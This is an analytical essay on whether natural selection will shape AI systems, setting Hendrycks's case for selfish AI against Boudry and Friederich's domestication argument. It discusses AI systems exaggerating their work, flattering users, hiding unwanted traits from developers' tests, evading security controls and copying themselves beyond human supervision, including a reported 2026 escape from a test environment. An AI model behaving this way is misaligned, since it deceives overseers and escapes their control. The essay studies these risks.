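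The feedback exponent p rises only when machines do more of the design work. Even then, p may stay below 1 if research gets harder too quickly. We can't tell from human evolution whether that will happen, because no brain in the fossil record redesigned itself.

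## Will natural selection stop acting on AI systems?

Engineers now do for machines much of what natural selection did for brains, but natural selection could still act on AI systems too. Some systems still leave more copies than others. If this difference shapes later systems, machines could acquire drives that nobody designed, and the machines that spread best might not be the most intelligent.

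### Machines without ancestors

The psychologist Steven Pinker shares Yann LeCun's view that AI won't seek power, because it never had to evolve. An engineer who builds a machine to plan delivery routes has no reason to make it want to dominate other machines.

*The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper by Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, explains this argument by comparing AI with intelligent aliens. Aliens might well be aggressive, because natural selection is the only known natural process that could have produced them. Even if other aliens had built them, the first designers in the chain would almost certainly have evolved. AI's designers evolved too, so if designed aliens could inherit their makers' vices, AI could as well, unless something about the way people build it prevents this.

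Language models could inherit such vices from the text they learn from, because evolved creatures wrote it. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that a model in a scenario about a rogue AI is just continuing the story, as it would if it declared its love in a romance. This plausibly explains where the behaviour comes from, but an AI agent with access to a bank account could still do real damage by acting out the story.

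Boudry also points to chess programs. Programmers have selected them for skill for decades, and the programs now play far better than any grandmaster without being harder to control. The example shows that skill doesn't automatically bring a desire for power. It is weaker evidence about general-purpose agents, because a chess program can only choose moves and has no model of itself as a program.

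Even if designed machines start without evolved drives, selection could produce some later. Yudkowsky gives a reason to doubt this in his essay *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*. He argues that selection can build complex traits only if copying is faithful and variation is frequent. Suppose a useful feature has a 90% chance of surviving each round of copying. After 20 rounds, only 12% of the descendants still have it, so most improvements disappear before later ones can build on them. If the chance is 99.9%, then 98% still have it.

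A company that founds a subsidiary may pass on its name and some of its habits, but new managers soon change much of the rest. Nanodevices, molecule-sized machines that could copy themselves, might instead vary too little. If their designers made copying errors almost impossible, every device would be the same and selection would have no differences to act on.

AI models are closer to the nanodevices. A computer can copy a model's file exactly, so even a million copies contain no variation. Developers supply the variation when they train new models, and each leading company releases only a few major ones a year. Human ancestors have gone through about 280,000 generations since they split from the ancestors of chimpanzees. The main families of language models have had far too few generations for blind selection to build anything complicated, although this could change if AI systems began to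 modify and copy themselves.

### Hendrycks's case for continued selection

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, argues that AI will meet all three conditions for natural selection: variation, inheritance and differences in the number of copies.

He expects variation because people want different things from AI. A company wants profit, an army wants a military advantage, and a private user wants an assistant that knows their habits. Groups of different models also tend to make better predictions than a single model, and a single weakness is less likely to make them all fail.

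Inheritance requires only that new systems resemble earlier ones. Developers often adapt an existing model, and even when they train one from scratch they reuse designs, data and training environments. An AI could also imitate another's behaviour. Hendrycks argues that even very fast progress would not end inheritance, as long as each version resembled the one just before it.

Some systems also spread more widely than others, because people use, copy and imitate the models that are more accurate, cheaper or easier to work with. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* likewise concludes that today's systems already meet the conditions for natural selection.

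Boudry and Friederich accept this part of the argument, but it proves little by itself. Hendrycks lists car designs, musical genres and legal systems as other things that meet the conditions for natural selection, and nobody fears that these will take over. He answers that AI systems are different because they can act for themselves and compete with people. When the conditions are met, some variants will spread, but predicting which ones requires knowledge of their environment.

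Hendrycks predicts that selfish variants will spread. By "selfish" he means behaviour that spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. He gives several reasons why such behaviour might pay:

- An AI whose rule is "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that never breaks it, so it may earn its owner more.
- Owners are less likely to switch off an AI that runs half their business than one they can easily do without.
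- A system that only appears useful may spread as well as one that really is. When people reward answers they believe to be correct, they also reward convincing mistakes and flattery.
- An AI with more money and influence can do more for its owner, so others may want to adopt it.

The size of these advantages depends on how well people enforce their rules. If an illegal shortcut earns a company $1 million and the fine is $20 million, the shortcut pays on average only if the chance of being caught is below 5%. Competition will therefore favour less scrupulous AI only where violations are unlikely to be caught.

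Hendrycks also considers why selection sometimes produces kindness. Animals may help others that will return the favour, relatives that share their genes, or members of their own group when it competes with other groups. He thinks none of these reasons would protect people from very capable AIs, which would gain as little from human favours as people gain from bargaining with ravens. People are also more closely related to cows than to any AI, and a group of AIs alone could do better than one that included humans.

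This argument assumes that people have nothing left to offer. At present, people own the computers, pay for the electricity and decide which models run. An AI could hardly spread unless it was useful to somebody, so selection favours AIs that at least seem helpful. The argument would be much stronger if AI systems could earn money and rent computers themselves.

Hendrycks compares IBM's chess program Deep Blue, which followed rules that engineers could inspect, with later systems that learn in ways their makers don't fully understand, and takes this as evidence that competition already erodes safety. Developers clearly gave up some transparency for capability, but the comparison doesn't show that models with selfish tendencies were copied more than others. Boudry cites a claim by the writer Will Rinehart that newer models score better on tests of whether they behave as people intend, and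 that competition has encouraged companies to build better tools for this. Those scores are evidence against a general decline in safety, but they only measure how models behave during tests.

Hendrycks also defines selfishness so broadly that his definition covers an AI that takes over a task and leaves a worker jobless, even if the AI has no idea that people exist. The same definition would cover a power loom. Many AI systems will probably be selfish in this sense, but that is no reason to expect them to resist being switched off.

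### Selection and alteration

Hendrycks supports his use of the three conditions with the Price equation, a formula that applies to anything people can count and copy. The equation also shows why meeting the conditions is not enough to establish his conclusion.

Let z be 1 for a system with a certain trait and 0 for a system without it, so that the average of z is the share of systems with the trait. Let w be the number of copies a system leaves. The change in the share is

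Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄

where w̄ is the average number of copies, Cov is the covariance (how strongly w and z rise together), E is the average over all systems, and Δz is the average difference in the trait between a system and its copies. The covariance term measures selection. The other term measures alteration during copying, such as changes that developers make.

Suppose that half of 100 systems exaggerate how well they have done their work. They look more useful, so people copy them 10% more often. If the 50 honest systems leave 50 copies, the 50 that exaggerate leave 55, and selection raises the trait's share by 2.4 percentage points, from 50% to 52.4%. Now suppose that developers also remove the trait from 20% of those 55 copies, or 11 of them. This alteration leaves the trait in 44 of the 105 copies, so its share falls by 10.5 percentage points, to 41.9%.

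If the same thing happens in every round of copying, the result depends heavily on how often developers succeed.

| Carriers' copies from which developers remove the trait | Share after one round | Share after ten rounds | Share in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 72% | 100% |
| 5% | 49.8% | 48% | 45% |
| 20% | 41.9% | 11% | 0% |

Selection favours the trait by the same 10% in every row, so natural selection can persist without determining the outcome. With these numbers, developers have to correct at least one copy in eleven to eliminate the trait.

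Alteration can also make things worse. If training accidentally taught 5% of the honest systems' copies to exaggerate, and developers corrected no exaggerating systems, the share that exaggerate would rise to 54.8% after one round. Selection would cause half of that rise, and the developers' mistake would cause the other half. Developers must also notice a trait before they can remove it, so a 20% correction rate may be realistic for obvious faults but much too high for subtle ones.

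### Breeding compared with blind selection

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith treats being "Darwinian" as a matter of degree. In the clearest cases, small random variations are common, copying is accurate but not perfect, offspring inherit from only one or two parents, and success depends more on an individual's own features than on luck. Small changes in design also tend to change success only slightly, so a population can improve gradually. Most computer viruses are marginal cases because they make copies of themselves but don't mutate.

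*The Selfish Machine* uses this framework to argue that AI development is only weakly Darwinian. Engineers plan many changes and can replace a whole design at once. Companies also borrow methods from their rivals, so a new model has many "parents". If a good method reaches every company within a year, no family of models keeps its advantage for long, so selection between families has little effect. According to Boudry and Friederich, the most important difference is that people choose which systems to keep.

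They compare this to domestication. Biologists usually call animals domesticated if people control their breeding. By that standard cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. Dog breeders have often selected for obedience and killed animals that attacked people, which produced nearly the opposite of selfishness. Developers have similar control over AI. GPT-5 exists because OpenAI decided to build it, not because GPT-4 competed with other models in the wild and left offspring.

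Domesticated AI systems are not necessarily safe. Breeders made some dogs aggressive on purpose, and an army could do the same with AI. Control over copying gives people a chance to choose the systems' traits, and the result depends on what those people want.

Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. He uses the broad meaning, which includes breeding, to show that selection acts on AI. But his evidence that selection produces selfishness comes mostly from wild animals, such as lions that kill their rivals' cubs. Dogs and dairy cows meet the same three conditions, and breeding has made them tamer.

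Hendrycks had anticipated part of this objection in an appendix. He argued that the distinction between natural and artificial selection is not useful for AI, because people under competitive pressure choose whatever keeps them in business. If every company must adopt the most ruthless AI or go bankrupt, it makes little difference that a person makes the choice.

Both arguments are partly right. A breeder's control matters much less if only one choice is viable. But companies have to obey laws and compete for customers, who may want safety. *The Selfish Machine* gives commercial aviation as an example. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers avoid dangerous airlines and governments regulate all of them. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.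 Nuclear power also became safer, despite early predictions that competition would lower standards.

These cases show that competition doesn't always favour dangerous products, but AI is harder to regulate. Engineers can list the limited number of ways a reactor can fail, but a general-purpose AI could cause harm in ways that nobody has thought of. Airline passengers also have an obvious interest in safety, while a customer may have much less reason to care if an AI harms somebody else.

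Boudry and Friederich admit that developers often don't understand how their models work inside. They reply that for most of history breeders knew nothing about genes, and sometimes got nasty surprises such as poisonous potatoes, but still chose which plants to grow.

Unlike a potato bred by a farmer, however, an AI might understand the selection criteria and hide the traits that would get it rejected. Boudry and Friederich object that this explanation is nearly circular, because a system would hide its selfishness to protect itself only if it was already selfish. They add that a truly Darwinian version would need selfishness to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it.

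The objection counts against the claim that selection creates selfishness, but selection could still change the form selfishness takes. Suppose that 10 of 100 variants have an unwanted trait because of accidents in training, and two of those 10 happen to conceal it. Developers reject the eight they can detect, which reduces the trait's share from 10% to about 2%. That is a success, but both remaining carriers conceal the trait, so developers will find nothing if they rely on the same test next time.

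Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that blind selection could make AI systems selfish and hard to remove if they "went feral", copying themselves and competing for computers and money without human supervision. *The Selfish Machine* takes an example from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagined an army breeding the perfect soldier in a walled jungle. Millions of robots fight for control of a factory there, and the winners use it to make more robots like themselves.

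The paper also argues that superintelligent machines would not submit to blind selection, because they could plan their own improvement. But planning doesn't end selection among the planners. People can decide how many children to have, but any genes that incline people to have more become more common. Machines could avoid this only if they agreed on limits to copying and enforced them, or if one system controlled all the others.

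### Breeders and ecosystems

A similar distinction is central to *Evolvable AI*, a paper by the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. They discuss systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve, and think these may soon emerge from current trends. In their "breeder" scenarios, people set the criteria and control reproduction, while in "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises from an open environment without that control.

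Boudry describes their examples of each. Genetic algorithms, which programmers have used since the 1960s, are a form of breeding. A program generates many solutions to a problem, keeps the best, then varies and recombines them. Tierra, an artificial world inside a computer, is closer to an ecosystem. Small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, and no person chose the winners. Parasites evolved, followed by parasites that lived on other parasites.

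The disputed case is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which improves AI programming agents. It picks an agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, tests that version and adds it to the archive if the result is promising. Because the agents write code, better agents may also be better at improving their successors. Müller and colleagues think methods like this are moving closer to an ecosystem.

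Boudry disagreed in May 2026, in the Quillette article *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* and on his own site. He pointed out that people had chosen the two sets of programming problems that largely decide which agents have offspring, and that no agent had copied itself outside the experiment. His argument is convincing on the present facts. A system can search on its own and still be under human control if people set the goal and can stop the search.

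Boudry reports that Müller and colleagues found his and Friederich's comparison with domestication falsely reassuring. People bred animals and crops for traits such as fur colour or seed size, which hardly affected whether people could control them. Developers select AI for intelligence, which could weaken human control. Boudry's example of chess programs doesn't answer this objection, because a general-purpose agent can use its intelligence on the people who supervise it. But the objection shows only that intelligence would help an AI to escape control, and the AI would also need some reason to try.

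Müller and colleagues also doubt that anyone is in overall charge of breeding. Once a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), anyone can copy and change the model. A developer may select for obedience, but a social media platform may then prefer versions that hold people's attention, and criminals may prefer versions that get past security filters. Boudry answers that domestication has usually involved many breeders. Medieval farmers had no central plan for their crops, and their different preferences produced different varieties. In his view, harm from a criminal's AI still results from what the criminal wants.

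It is reasonable to call this domestication, but not very reassuring. When there are many breeders, no single person can withdraw a harmful variety, and one careless owner could let a system copy itself freely. The ecosystem scenario could therefore begin even if nearly everyone preferred obedient AI.

Müller and colleagues warn that such a population could be hard to eliminate, because imperfect controls select for systems that evade them, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose a security program deletes 99.9% of a million copies. The remaining thousand can restore the population with ten doublings. If they survived because of a trait their copies inherit, the program will work less well the next time.

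Boudry accepts this and expects some AI systems to go feral eventually, but he doesn't expect a catastrophe. Computer viruses and security software have competed for decades without either winning permanently, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. People could also use obedient AI systems to hunt down feral ones. He acknowledges one exception, that humans drove several large animals to extinction, although those animals had no equally intelligent allies. A reader of the essay added that feral dogs keep many of the traits people bred into them, so an AI that escaped might stay fairly docile for a while.

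Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) continued the exchange in the journal in July with *Reply to Boudry*. They argued that breeding can fail even while people control it, because developers can judge complicated systems only by how they behave, and tests may miss rare disasters. For example, if a model fails dangerously once in 100,000 uses, 10,000 tests have only about a 10% chance of revealing the failure, but a billion uses would produce about 10,000 failures. Müller and colleagues also say that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions, exploiting weaknesses in other computers to do so, which they take as a sign that an ecosystem could form.

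In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replied that dog breeders also judged animals by their behaviour. He argued that deception in the biological sense requires a stake in the result. False eyespots became common in moths because moths that had them left more offspring, while a language model's chance of being copied doesn't depend on whether it deceives the person using it. This is probably true of a single conversation but less true over several versions, because developers learn from what users prefer, and a model that flatters people successfully may influence how its successor behaves.

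A reader of that essay thought an incident in July 2026 had already erased the distinction between domesticated and feral AI. OpenAI's agents had broken out of a closed test environment, attacked the AI company Hugging Face and set up short-lived workspaces to avoid detection. The agents did escape human control for a time, but for natural selection to act on them, some would also have had to pass on inherited differences over many rounds of copying. A brief escape doesn't allow enough time for that, though a longer one could.

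The two sides agree more about policy than about the size of the danger. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, but he objects to his opponents' appeal to the precautionary principle because delaying a useful technology can also lead to deaths. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until it is translated into measurable thresholds. One such threshold might be the number of rounds of copying a system can complete without a person's approval.

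### Does selection favour intelligence?

Most of this dispute is about whether machines will become dangerous, but the same pressures affect how intelligent they become. The table classifies today's main pressures and adds uncontrolled copying for comparison.

| Pressure | Who sets the criterion | Who controls copying | What it mainly favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training objectives | Developers, often using people's ratings | Developers | Ability at whatever the training measures |
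| Users' choices | Users | Developers, or anyone if the weights are public | Adoption |
| Market competition | No single person; customers, investors and rivals together | Companies | Adoption, and intelligence if customers will pay for it |
| Automated search over designs | The people who choose the tests | A program, within limits that people set | Ability on the tests |
| Uncontrolled copying | Nobody | The AI systems themselves | Survival and spread |

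Training, the process that raises intelligence most, is also the least like natural selection. It usually adjusts one model's parameters repeatedly instead of breeding from a population. Boudry quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who says that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, designs and training methods, "not whole systems facing survival pressures". A training method can therefore become common because it produces capable models, without models competing to survive.

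Users may reward intelligence only weakly. Suppose that any leading model can answer 95% of a person's questions. One model answers 90% of the remaining, harder questions correctly and another answers 60%, so overall they succeed 99.5% and 98% of the time. Most people would hardly notice the difference, and might choose the second model because it was cheaper, faster or more flattering. A laboratory that asked only hard questions would choose the first.

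Market competition reflects the choices of both kinds of customer. It can fund great increases in intelligence, as it has in recent years, but it can also make a small, cheap model the most widely used. Both can happen at once, because revenue from ordinary users can pay for research on a leading model that few of them need.

Automated search comes closest to Good's process, because it can select for skill at improving AI. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry's institute, says that evolving systems may overcome obstacles that are difficult for today's learning systems. Evolutionary methods have often beaten deliberate design on problems with too many possible combinations to check. But people need a good test of what they want, because if a program can pass by memorising the answers, the search will favour programs that memorise over programs that understand.

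With uncontrolled copying, intelligence could even be a disadvantage. In Tierra, some parasites did well by being shorter than their hosts and using the hosts' instructions to copy themselves. Large AI models would be at a similar disadvantage. Over a connection that carries 100 megabytes a second, a 10-gigabyte model takes 100 seconds to copy, so it could make a hundred copies in the nearly three hours that a 1,000-gigabyte model needs for one. The larger model also needs far more expensive computers to run. Greater intelligence would spread only if it helped a system find or keep more computing power than it used.
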